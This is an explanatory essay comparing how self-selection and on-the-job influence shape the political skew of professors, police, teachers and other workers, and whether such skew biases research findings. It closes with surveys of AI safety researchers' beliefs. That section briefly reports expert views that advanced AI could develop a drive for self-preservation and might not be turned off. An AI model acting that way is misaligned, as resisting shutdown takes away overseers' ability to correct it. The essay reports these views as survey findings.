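Conservatives who enter academia can also avoid bias by hiding their views. For *Passing on the Right* (2016), the political scientists Jon Shields and Joshua Dunn interviewed 153 conservative professors. One compared being a conservative in academia to being gay in Mississippi in 1950. Phillips notes that conservative scholars often talk of staying in the closet until they have tenure, and his data offer slight evidence that some do. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about 5 to 1 among law professors whose politics were publicly visible,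 but by 3.2 to 1 among the 128 whose politics appeared only in voter records.

Shields and Dunn nevertheless concluded that academia treats conservatives better than its right-wing critics claim. This makes it less likely that most of the skew comes from conservatives leaving after they are hired. But Shields and Dunn interviewed only professors, so they didn't hear from conservatives who failed to get a job or gave up early. Universities might still be rejecting conservative applicants, even if the conservatives they hire are happy.

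*Political diversity will improve social psychological science* attributes the shortage of non-liberals in social psychology to self-selection, hostile climate and discrimination. The graduate adviser at Patheos also thinks both choice and bias matter, and would like researchers to compare the size of their effects, but knows of no good way to do it. One possible way builds on Gross's suggestion, in Inside Higher Ed, of telling talented right-leaning students that academia is open to them. Researchers could give this message, along with the audit results, to a random half of a large group of promising students and follow both halves for several years. If conservatives who received it applied for doctorates more often than those who didn't, expected rejection must have been keeping some of them away. Comparing their later success in getting academic jobs with that of liberals who had similar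 records would help show whether they had been right to expect rejection.

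## What do the police and other occupations show?

Researchers can't easily measure how much academic work changes people's politics, because universities don't hire by lottery or exam score. Police forces and some other public employers use exams, so researchers can compare applicants who got a job with those who didn't. Depending on the occupation, these studies attribute between none and about 40% of the political skew to the job itself.

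Police officers lean the opposite way from professors. *Political Diversity in U.S. Police Agencies* (Ba and colleagues, 2025) matched nearly 250,000 officers at 99 of the 100 largest local agencies to voter records. About 32% of the officers were Republicans, compared with 14% of voting-age civilians in the same areas (Dolan, 2025, *Police forces lean Republican, but partisan politics don’t greatly influence officer actions*).

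### Before they join

Part of this skew exists before people join the police. Reny, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers...*, used the HERI surveys of first-year students that Keskintürk also used. Of 13.2 million students who entered college between 1967 and 2010, about 108,000 planned to become police officers. They differed from other students on 29 of 33 questions about subjects such as race, immigration, gay rights, drugs and crime, and mostly leaned further right.

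The differences were modest, averaging 0.11 standard deviations on the questions where the future officers clearly leaned right. Reny and colleagues calculate that the differences between future officers and other students were 41% to 50% as large as those between serving officers and the public in two other studies. That suggests early selection matters, but it doesn't show that selection explains half of the police's lean to the right. Many students who plan a police career never join, and many officers decide later. The study also compared future officers with other students, not with the public.

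On 24 of the 33 questions, the rightward gap between students who planned a police career and other students was smaller among women than among men. Women who planned a police career were also more supportive of gay rights than other women. Non-white students who wanted to join the police were usually to the right of other non-white students.

*The Limits of Merit* (Wirsching, 2026) studies the next steps at the New York City Police Department. The last column of the table is the Republican share divided by the Democratic share.

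| Stage | Democrats | Republicans | Republicans per Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters eligible to apply | 57% | 12% | 0.21 |
| Passed the entry exam | 47% | 21% | 0.45 |
| Hired | 35% | 32% | 0.91 |

The number of Republicans per Democrat roughly doubled between the first two stages and doubled again between the exam and hiring. The application and acceptance ratios in the odds formula were therefore about equally important. Exam scores don't explain the second doubling, because among candidates with similar scores, Republicans were about 8 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be hired. That is a large gap, since only 13% of all candidates were hired.

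The department might favour Republicans in its psychological tests and character checks. Democrats may also give up more often during a very long process, as the department typically waited 948 days before calling candidates from its list. Wirsching can't separate the two explanations.

The party records are also a problem because they date from 2021, after many of the candidates had started work. If the job makes people Republican, some of the apparent hiring gap is an effect of the job. Leaving out people who had switched between the two main parties hardly changed the result, but the data didn't identify people who had moved from no party to the Republicans.

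### What police work adds

Goncalves and Tuttle (2024), in *Police Work and Political Identity*, measured how police work affects party registration. They followed people in Florida who took the state's police certification exam between 2013 and 2019. Those who passed were already more Republican than those who failed, so Goncalves and Tuttle compared how much each group changed. Before the exam, Republican registration followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, it rose by 1.6 percentage points more among those who passed.

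Passing the exam isn't the same as becoming an officer, since some people who passed never joined and some who failed passed later. Passing raised the chance of working as an officer by about 30 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the job is:

> 1.6 points ÷ 0.30 = about 5.4 points (using unrounded figures)

In the sample, 46.9% of officers were Republicans, compared with 33.2% of Florida's registered voters. The job accounts for 5.4 points of this 13.7-point gap, or about 40%. The other 60% is selection, which includes both who applies and whom departments hire.

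The increase came entirely from people who weren't Republicans before the exam, and the economists found no effect among Black applicants. New officers also voted more often and donated more to Republican candidates.

People who passed an earlier test, which let them start training, but then failed the final exam showed no shift toward the Republican Party. This suggests that those who passed the final exam would not have become Republicans anyway, and that training alone doesn't cause the shift.

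In Columbus, Ohio, Goncalves and Tuttle had exact scores, so they could compare applicants just above and just below the pass mark. Those just above it were later more likely to vote in Republican primaries. The difference appeared mainly in years when narrowly passing made someone much more likely to be hired, as we would expect if the job caused it. However, the 40% figure comes only from Florida, where they knew who had passed but not by how much.

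The 40% also applies to fairly recent recruits. Across all Florida police agencies, the Republican share is 22 points higher than among voters. If the job's effect stayed at 5.4 points, it would explain about a quarter of that larger gap. But the effect seems to grow with time in the job, so it could explain more or less than 40% of the gap for long-serving officers.

### Firefighters and teachers

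Firefighters help show which parts of police work change people's politics. Like police officers, they have secure public jobs, take a civil service exam and work with many Republicans. If any of these were enough to make people Republican, firefighters should change too. Goncalves and Tuttle used the same method on Florida's firefighter applicants and found no increase in Republican registration.

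Republican colleagues seem to influence police recruits. Recruits who weren't already Republicans changed more when they joined departments with more Republican officers, and the economists estimate that colleagues account for about 30% of the effect on this group. The rest may come from the work itself. Police officers deal with conflict and crime, while firefighters spend more time on equipment and physical tasks. In a 2000 survey in Philadelphia, 52% of officers agreed that the misery and cruelty they saw every day gave police a different view of human nature.

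Extra income is unlikely to explain the police effect, because people who moved into policing from other work earned slightly less. The firefighter estimate is good evidence that the effect isn't common to all public jobs. But the estimate is imprecise, and the employment records covered only some fire departments, so it can't rule out a small effect on firefighters.

Schoolteachers are closer to professors. *Why Are Bureaucrats More Left-Wing?* (Coyoli, Davies and colleagues, 2026) studied 77,709 people who took exams for permanent teaching jobs in Brazil's public schools. Teachers there were 20 percentage points more likely than the average Brazilian to support redistribution and 30 points less likely to say they had voted for the right-wing president Jair Bolsonaro.

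A typical respondent answered the survey about four years after the exam. By then, people who had narrowly won a job were no further left than people who had narrowly missed one, and on some questions they were more conservative. The whole skew was already present among applicants, and Coyoli and colleagues conclude that right-leaning Brazilians don't apply.

Only 10% of the candidates responded, although 23% did near the cutoff, where the study makes its comparison. Some candidates who didn't get a job may also have been teaching in private schools or on temporary contracts, so the study tests the effect of a permanent public job better than the effect of teaching. It still counts against the idea that working for the state makes people want a larger state, which some theorists had used to explain professors' politics.

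### People who change employers

Most employers don't use exams, so *Political Sorting in the U.S. Labor Market* (Chinoy and Koenen, 2024) instead matched LinkedIn profiles to voter records for 34.5 million American workers. A Democrat's or Republican's colleague was 10% more likely to share their party than expected from the local population. By the same measure, workplaces were more divided by party than by race, but less than by gender.

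To find out why, the economists looked at about 1.1 million people who had changed jobs once. Suppose two people make similar moves from company A to company B, one in 2015 and the other in 2017, and we check their party registration in 2016. The later mover hasn't worked at B yet, so any political resemblance to B's staff must come from selection. The earlier mover's resemblance can come from both selection and B's influence, so subtracting the later mover's resemblance from it leaves B's influence.

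The economists estimated the influence at 0.017 and selection at 0.061. Each number is the increase in a worker's chance of belonging to a party if the party's share of colleagues rises from zero to 100%. The workplace's share of the total is therefore:

> 0.017 ÷ (0.017 + 0.061) = 22%

This is the source of the rough split of 80% selection and 20% influence, which is an average across workers. The influence was 0.050, or about 40% of the total, for people who weren't registered with either main party in 2012, and almost exactly zero for registered Democrats and Republicans.

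Even the effect on uncommitted workers is small. If the share of Democrats among their colleagues rose by 24 percentage points, their own chance of registering as a Democrat would rise by about 1.2 points. But the workers had spent only one to three years in the new job, and people seldom update their registration, so the long-run effect could be larger.

Selection here also includes how employers hire. They may prefer people with certain politics or hire through networks of similar people. Chinoy and Koenen therefore ran separate experiments on what workers themselves want.

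### The price of a congenial job

The first experiment tested an ideological amenity, the liberal values that some companies advertise. Companies with many Democratic employees describe themselves with words such as "community", "diversity" and "sustainability" more often than other companies in the same industry do. The economists used a language model to write about 30,000 job advertisements, half of which emphasised such values. They then asked people to choose between advertisements for similar jobs at different salaries.

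The median Democrat would give up 2.9% of pay for the liberal version, and the median Republican would give up 2.4% to avoid it. A quarter of Democrats would give up more than 6.0%, and a quarter of Republicans more than 6.9%. In a second survey, people would give up 8% to 10% of their pay to avoid a company that donated to the other party.

This is some of the best evidence so far for part of the typing theory. The wording alone changed who found a job attractive, so an employer's political image can affect choices even if the work stays the same. In the economists' model, preferences this small add up to about as much political separation between workplaces as the economists observed.

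But the choices were hypothetical, and people saw only job titles that already interested them. So the experiment shows how people choose between employers, not whether a conservative student would consider becoming a professor.

Ordinary job benefits seem less important for political sorting. When Chinoy and Koenen reanalysed an older survey, Democrats and Republicans similarly valued benefits such as working from home. They also didn't differ significantly in how much they would pay for frequent chances to help their community. This makes it less likely that liberals choose different jobs simply because they care more about doing good, although people may disagree about which jobs do good.

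### What economics students learn

Researchers have long used economics students to separate the effects of selection from those of teaching, usually by measuring selfishness. A study by the economist Daniele Girardi casts doubt on the idea that studying economics leads students to treat self-interest as normal. The idea is plausible because, as he explains in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, students keep meeting models of self-interested people.

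Most of the evidence favours selection. Frey and Meier (2003) found that business students were more selfish than the average student because more selfish people chose the subject, while students of political economy were no more selfish than average. During their studies, economics students became somewhat less willing to contribute money, but medical and veterinary students' willingness fell further. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed the decline to studying economics.

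*Are Business Students More Self-Interested Than Law Students?* (Miragaya-Casillas, Aguayo-Estremera and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2025) followed business and law students over time to test the effect of a standard microeconomics course. It also attributed the differences mainly to selection and found no evidence that the course changed students.

Teaching may still affect what students believe about other people. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde surveyed more than 500 students for *Economics students*. First-year economics students already described themselves as more self-interested than other students did, and so did older ones. But only the older economics students were more likely than others to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work.

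Espín and colleagues conclude that students choose economics because of their preferences but acquire some of their beliefs from studying it. Their survey compared different people at each stage, so dropouts could have affected the result. If they are right, a finding about people's values may be a poor guide to how a field shapes its members' factual beliefs.

### Leaving because of politics

People can also leave a job because their politics don't fit. Chinoy and Koenen cite two studies in which political misfits were more likely to leave, one of investment professionals (Bermiss and McDonald 2018) and one of physicians (Bonica and colleagues 2020). But a doctor who leaves a conservative practice for a liberal one is still a doctor, so departures like this can make individual workplaces more one-sided without changing the politics of the profession.

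The police studies show little attrition of this kind. In Florida, non-Republican officers who didn't become Republicans left at about the same rate as Republican officers. In New York, the median Republican retired after 22.1 years and the median Democrat after 21.3. Dismissals and terminations made up 2% of Democrats' departures and 1.3% of Republicans'. Wirsching estimates that if officers in both parties stayed equally long, the number of Democrats in the force, about 12,000, would change by fewer than 20 a year.

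### Does party predict conduct?

An occupation's skew matters more if members with different politics do the job differently. In Dallas, Goncalves and Tuttle found that Republican officers made more arrests for minor crimes and used more force than other officers. Their arrests were also slightly more likely to end in a conviction, and fewer complaints against them were upheld. Wirsching cites a 2023 study by Donahue in which Democratic officers made fewer traffic stops and arrests, used less force and showed smaller racial disparities.

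Ba and colleagues found almost no such differences in Chicago and Houston. Republican and Democratic officers working in similar circumstances made about the same number of stops and arrests and used force about equally often. In one of the few exceptions, white Democratic officers in Chicago made more arrests for violent crime than white Republican officers, contrary to the stereotype.

The cities may really differ, but the methods could also explain some of the conflict between the results. In Chicago and Houston, the researchers used shift records to compare officers doing similar tasks at similar times and places. In Dallas, the economists compared officers in the same large patrol division in the same month, adjusting for how many calls they answered. Officers of different parties might have worked different hours or streets within a division, which could look like a difference in conduct.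 Race doesn't explain the Dallas result, because the differences in force and minor arrests also appeared among white officers.

The closer comparison deserves more weight, so party probably has at most a modest effect on what officers do in the same situation. Jonathan Mummolo, one of the researchers, told Dolan that similar training and professional incentives might lead officers to behave alike. A politically one-sided force could still affect which policies its leaders choose, but these comparisons don't test that.

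### Why the split varies

The table compares the estimates of how much the job contributes. They don't all divide up the same thing.

| Group | What the researchers explained | Share due to the job or workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Florida police (Goncalves and Tuttle) | Officers' party gap from registered voters | About 40% |
| Florida firefighters (Goncalves and Tuttle) | Change in party after joining | No effect detected |
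| Brazilian teachers (Coyoli and colleagues) | Teachers' gap from the public in political attitudes | No leftward effect detected |
| US workers who changed jobs once (Chinoy and Koenen) | Link between a worker's party and colleagues' party | 22% |
| Those without a main party in 2012 (Chinoy and Koenen) | The same link | About 40% |

The two 40% figures are similar only by coincidence, because one describes how police officers came to differ from the public and the other describes how uncommitted workers came to resemble their colleagues.

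Occupations also differ in the work itself, the politics of colleagues, the time people spend in the job and the number of recruits who haven't made up their minds. This last difference would change the split even if two jobs were equally persuasive. Suppose 30% of the public hold some view, and each of two jobs converts a tenth of the recruits who don't hold it.

> If 40% of recruits already hold the view: the job adds 6 points, the final share is 46%, and the job explains 6 of the 16 points above the public (38%)
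>
> If 80% of recruits already hold the view: the job adds 2 points, the final share is 82%, and the job explains 2 of the 52 points above the public (4%)

A low percentage can therefore mean that a job rarely changes people's views, or that most of its recruits already held the views common in that job. None of these studies gives a figure for professors, and neither the 40% for Florida's police nor the 22% for job changers can be used as one. To separate the effect of the job from the views recruits bring to it in another field, a researcher has to measure what recruits believed before they joined and how the views of similar people who didn't join changed over the same years.

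## Does a one-sided membership bias a field's findings?

A political skew distorts a field's findings only if members' views affect their work and nothing corrects the resulting errors. We therefore can't judge whether professors' research is wrong just by knowing why they lean left. Choosing members fairly doesn't guarantee unbiased results, and a field that turns away good conservatives can still get its facts right.

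In *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), José Duarte and five colleagues make the best-known argument that a one-sided membership biases a field's findings. They wrote about social psychology, where liberals outnumber conservatives by more than ten to one. They argue that even if self-selection explained the whole imbalance, the scientific case for recruiting conservatives would still hold, and only the moral case would be weaker.

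### From shared values to wrong results

Duarte and colleagues argue that one-sided membership can bias which questions researchers ask. They say social psychologists had called stereotypes inaccurate since the 1930s without testing them. Some stereotypes can be tested, for example by comparing people's guesses about a group's high school dropout rate with the true rate. Clark McCauley, one of the field's few avowed conservatives, published such a test with a co-author in 1978, and dozens of later studies found that many stereotypes are fairly accurate.

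Researchers also choose which situations to study. The psychologist Altemeyer asked people about compulsory prayer in schools. Those who scored high on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, as social conservatives tend to, favoured Christian prayer in American schools over Muslim prayer in Arab ones. Low scorers opposed both, and Altemeyer concluded that they were fairer. But people who object to all compulsory prayer can't show favouritism when asked about it. Jarret Crawford, one of Duarte's co-authors, asked about voluntary prayer instead, and the low scorers favoured Muslims over Christians.

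Next, values can affect how researchers define what they measure. A 2010 study that tried to explain the "denial of environmental realities" counted people as denying the limits to growth if they agreed that the Earth has plenty of resources as long as we learn to develop them. Someone can hold that opinion about human ingenuity without denying any fact. Duarte and his colleagues suggest a "turnabout test", which involves imagining a conservative field that publishes studies of "the denial of the benefits of a strong military". If that sounds biased, the original label probably is too.

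Finally, mistakes that support most members' views may get less scrutiny. In a 1975 experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript comparing the mental health of left-wing student activists and other students. Everyone saw the same methods, but half read that the activists were healthier and half that they were less healthy. The more liberal reviewers rated the manuscript more publishable, and its statistics better, when the result favored the activists. The less liberal reviewers showed no such bias.

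A small difference in scrutiny can have a large effect when reviewers share the same views. Suppose a reviewer misses 60% of the flawed papers whose conclusions he or she likes and 40% of those whose conclusions he or she dislikes. A journal publishes a flawed paper only if two reviewers both miss the problem:

> Two liberal reviewers: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of flawed papers with liberal conclusions get through, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of those with conservative conclusions
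>
> One reviewer from each side: 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of both kinds get through

If both reviewers are liberal, the errors a journal publishes lean left even if both are honest. With one reviewer from each side, the journal still publishes errors, but they don't favour either side.

Duarte and colleagues expect a one-sided membership to bias findings mainly in research on subjects that matter to the left, such as race, gender and inequality, and in research on conservatives themselves. They don't think most of social psychology is affected.

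### What the critics said

The journal published 33 replies. *Political diversity in social psychology* (Crawford, 2015) reports that none of the respondents denied that a political imbalance could in principle distort a field's conclusions. They disagreed mostly about how much harm it does and whether recruiting conservatives would help.

Alice Eagly, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, thought the examples were one-sided. Gordon Allport, who helped found research on stereotypes, wrote in 1954 that they could contain a "kernel of truth", and Eagly cited her own work showing that beliefs about sex differences are often accurate. This weakens the stereotype example. She also argued that the field tends to correct biased work over time because liberal scientists have to follow the same rules of evidence as everyone else. Even so, the field can be wrong for decades before it corrects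 itself.

Ditto, Wojcik and colleagues (2015) doubted that adding conservatives would reduce a field's bias. Their analysis of more than 30 experiments found that liberals and conservatives were about equally biased in judging political evidence, and some other studies suggest that knowledgeable people are more biased. They expected the change to split the literature into two camps, each defending its own methods, rather than bring researchers closer to agreement. In the reviewer example, the balance could come from each side blocking the other's papers, including the sound ones. Still, readers of a divided literature at least know there is a dispute.

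Andrew Gelman, a statistician, and Neil Gross, the sociologist behind the typing theory, made the most damaging objection. They had seen no evidence that social sciences with more politically diverse members generally produce better research. Crawford and his co-authors answered that nobody would demand such evidence before supporting other kinds of diversity, such as gender. That may be a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. The most direct support in the original article is a 1965 study in which pairs of one liberal and one conservative found more creative solutions to problems quite unlike research, such as how to fund a half-built church.

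Other critics thought liberals could correct their own bias. David Funder, a personality psychologist, recommended asking how one would react if the same evidence had pointed the other way. The article gives this some support, since none of its six authors identifies as conservative. But Evan Charney of Duke University noticed that they too had overlooked an embedded value. They suggested that liberals might like academic work because liberals are more "open to experience", but one standard questionnaire scores people as less open if they look to religious authorities for moral guidance. Part of the link between openness and liberalism may therefore come from the questions.

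### The same data, analysed by 71 teams

These arguments show how bias could arise. Researchers can test whether it does by giving people with different views the same evidence and comparing their conclusions.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) uses an earlier experiment in which 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, received the same survey data and had to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, using different countries, years, definitions and statistical methods.

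The table shows the average results before any adjustment. A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programmes. Other participants scored each team's methods without seeing its results.

| Teams' view of immigration | Number of teams | Average estimate | Average score for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
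| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The pattern fits the teams' views, but the gap between the favourable and unfavourable teams was only 0.033. It grew to 0.085 after Borjas, an economist, and Breznau, a sociologist, adjusted for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience. The adjusted gap was enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of results to the 63rd.

Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the adjusted gap to combinations of five choices, such as whether to count all immigrants in a country or only recent arrivals. The data can't show whether teams chose methods because they liked the answers. The two-thirds figure may be too high, because the teams used 58 different combinations, and the "expected" result for any combination that only one team used was just that team's own average.

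Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the main result but found that it depended on how the study had classified disciplines. Some categories contained only one team. Adjusting for such a category absorbs that team's whole result, so the team no longer affects the estimate of ideology. Four teams dropped out this way, and their results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to bring them back, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

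The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that only three of 84 versions of the analysis, the original and two close variants, produced a significant effect. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. They had earlier reported significant effects in 88% of their own 883 versions, using a looser threshold for significance. Both sides chose which versions to include, so these counts also depend partly on researchers' choices.

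Gelman (2026), in *The new rule in economics*, thinks the underlying problem is noisy data. He points out that even a weak estimate is some evidence about the direction of an effect, provided nobody selected it for its result, but whether anyone did so here is disputed. Only nine teams were unfavourable, and a reader of the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, so they would welcome a negative estimate. The experiment clearly shows that competent researchers can get different answers from the same data, but it is poor evidence that their politics explain the differences and too imprecise to rule that out.

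### Do liberal findings replicate less often?

If psychologists accept weak evidence for liberal conclusions, those conclusions should fail more often when researchers repeat the studies. Reinero and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, tested this with 194 papers whose studies other researchers had already repeated. The repeat studies had more than 1.3 million participants in total. The team was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree about the answer design the test together.

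Doctoral students in psychology, and then a separate online sample of Americans, rated how liberal or conservative each paper's summary was. Both groups included people from across the political spectrum. Liberal findings were no less likely to replicate than conservative ones, whichever group did the rating. Papers with a stronger slant in either direction were somewhat less likely to replicate, but the evidence for this was modest. The strength of the original statistics predicted replication more consistently than slant did.

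This is good evidence against the idea that psychologists let weak statistics pass when the conclusion is liberal. It is much weaker evidence about the other problems Duarte and colleagues describe. If a questionnaire labels an opinion as "denial", a second team using it will probably get the same result and repeat the mistake. Replications also can't reveal the studies that nobody thought to run. The title of a Scientific American article by members of the team, *Researchers' Politics Don't Undermine Their Scientific Results*, is therefore broader than the study can support. The raters also judged the politics of the findings, which may differ from the researchers' politics.

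### Economists and the top tax rate

Economics is easier to test than most social sciences because it has more Republicans to compare with Democrats. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, used campaign donations and petitions to identify the politics of 2,471 economists. They trained a computer model to recognise phrases that left-leaning and right-leaning economists use, and checked it on economists whose papers were not in the training data.

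The model predicted their politics well, even among economists in the same subfield. That alone doesn't show bias, since people with different politics may study different things. So the researchers also looked at published estimates of the same quantities, such as the effect of minimum wages or job training. Economists whose writing looked left-leaning tended to report estimates that support government intervention, and those whose writing looked right-leaning tended to report estimates that support free markets.

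The clearest example concerns taxes on the rich. If high earners report much less income when taxes rise, a high rate raises less money. A standard formula for the top rate that raises the most is:

> top rate = 1 ÷ (1 + a × e)

Here *e* is the percentage by which top earners' reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar they keep rises by 1%. The number *a* describes how income is spread among the rich and is often put at about 1.5 for the United States. With that value, an *e* of 0.2 gives a top tax rate of 77%, and an *e* of 0.44 gives 60%. Jelveh and colleagues found the same drop from 77% to 60% when they moved from the estimate with the most left-wing authorship to the one with the most right-wing.

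Those are the two extremes, so the typical gap between left- and right-leaning economists is smaller. The researchers also don't claim that politics caused the difference. An economist who finds that high taxes do little damage might move left as a result, or economists on each side may have learned different methods. Still, the study suggests that some connection between economists' politics and their results remains despite peer review and statistical training.

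### When a skew does harm

A simple model separates the effect of a researcher's views from the effect of having many researchers with the same views. Suppose the true value lies halfway between the two sides' typical results, and each side misses it by the same amount in opposite directions. Then:

> average error of the field = error on each side × (share on one side − share on the other)

If the two sides are each off by 8 points in opposite directions and the field is evenly split, the errors cancel. If the split is three to one, the average is off by 4 points, and at nine to one it is off by 6.4. Running more studies doesn't help, because the new ones have the same slant. But if views have no effect on results, the field's average is right even if everyone votes the same way. The model's weakest assumption is that the truth lies in the middle. One side may be right, and Ditto and colleagues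 warn against replacing a liberal bias with an automatic belief that both sides are equally good or bad.

How much researchers' views affect their results depends first on how much freedom they have in the analysis. In the immigration experiment, 103 decisions were recorded that more than one team made, and no two teams made the same set of major decisions. A chemist measuring a boiling point has far fewer decisions to make. Researchers can reduce this freedom by publishing their methods in advance, as Reinero and colleagues did, though they still choose the question and the definitions.

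Errors also do less damage when data or events expose them. A weather forecaster finds out tomorrow whether today's forecast was right. A claim that conservatives "rationalise" inequality has no such test, because people who disagree about what counts as rationalising will interpret the same evidence differently. Forecasts of a catastrophe from AI are also hard to check, because it may be too late to act by the time events show whether they were right.

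Where events don't settle a question, the field depends more on its critics, who don't have to be members. Kevin Binning and David Sears, in another of the 33 replies, argued that social psychology's political blind spots matter less when other social sciences examine the same problems. But outsiders can help only if insiders judge their work fairly. Borjas and Breznau cite a Norwegian experiment in which researchers rated an identical study design more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. A critic with an unwelcome result may therefore need better evidence than a supporter does to be taken as seriously.

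### The genetic fallacy

None of this justifies rejecting a finding because liberals produced it. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

A claim's origin can still matter to someone who can't check the evidence and has to rely on the researchers' word. How much their report should change that person's mind depends on a ratio:

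> weight of a report = chance they would report the claim if it were true ÷ chance they would report it if it were false

Suppose the claim seems as likely to be true as false. If the researchers would report it 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio of those rates is 4, and their report raises the claim's probability from 50% to 80%. If their views would lead them to report it 90% of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. Treating this uninformative report as evidence against the claim would be the genetic fallacy.

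Likewise, agreement among ten researchers is much better evidence if they reached their conclusion separately than if they all relied on the same doubtful assumption. Reading their studies can reveal such an assumption, and then their politics matter much less. But even a careful reader sees only the studies that somebody chose to run. If nobody in the field wanted to ask a question, the field's published evidence can be misleading even when every paper is sound.

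## What did people in AI safety believe before they joined?

Several people who work in AI safety remember worrying about AI long before they took a job in the field. But no published study has measured the same people's beliefs about AI risk before and after they joined. The other evidence comes from surveys of current members and studies of how people, most of whom never joined, react to arguments about AI risk.

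### Party and risk belief

The most detailed survey of the field's members covered their politics but not what they used to believe. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey by the company AE Studio of about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. About 55% were progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. These results look much like those of the faculty surveys, although the labels differ and some of the researchers worked outside the United States.

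Berg and colleagues think the shortage of conservatives in AI safety could cause the same problems as in academia, especially as more of the field's work involves policy advocacy. But in this field, people's beliefs about the risk matter more than their party. A conservative who sees a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe has a much stronger reason to help prevent one than a progressive who puts the chance at one in a million. Outsiders also consult the field mainly to learn how large the danger is. If members joined because they already thought it was large, that could affect the answer they give more directly than how they vote.

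The survey offers only hints about how members came to worry. The AI safety researchers surveyed scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. According to the survey, this may be part of what draws people to AI safety. Such traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, so this would be self-selection. But the survey measured personality after people had joined, and thinking about catastrophes every day might make someone more anxious.

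More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The true share among alignment researchers may be lower, because nearly all the respondents found the survey through a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing AI risk.

Most members didn't expect AI with broadly human-level abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) within five years, but they wrongly thought their colleagues did. If insiders make this mistake, a sceptic deciding whether to apply could easily make it too.

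### How entrants say they arrived

The best data on what brought people into AI safety come from a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, whose team ran the survey, describes it in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 11% named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

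Something can influence a person's career without influencing their beliefs. A student might join a university group because she is already worried about AI and wants to find out what she can do. Another might join to meet people and become worried there. Both would list the group as an influence.

Bergal also published eight personal stories, which contain a little more detail about beliefs. Max decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for this to go well. He didn't know that anyone was working on the problem. Adam thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but he didn't expect to live to see it. He became convinced the problem was urgent after he joined a reading group at Harvard and saw language models improve.

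Others seem to have become concerned through contact with the field. Aric attended a workshop on AI risk in 2022 and left persuaded that AI safety was "a big deal". Catherine became interested through arguments with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group, part of a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Ryan moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival.

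Whether these people selected themselves depends on what counts as joining. If it means taking a job, most of those whose stories include when they became concerned already believed in the danger. If it means attending a first reading group or workshop, several came to believe in it through the field, which is closer to socialisation. Academia has a clearer boundary, because people have to enrol in a doctorate.

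Eight stories can't show how common each path is. Bergal picked people whose work she thinks is valuable, and she was making the case for the kind of programmes her team funds. The AI model Claude wrote the summaries from their accounts, and she edited them lightly. The stories don't include anyone who went to the same workshops and left unconvinced. People may also remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were.

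### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

If learning about AI risk makes people worry, experts who know more about it should be more concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten responded.

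Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The table shows average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

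| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but the published percentages and averages suggest there were only seven or eight. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

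Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78%). Respondents could agree with this without thinking a catastrophe was likely. 43% also said the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

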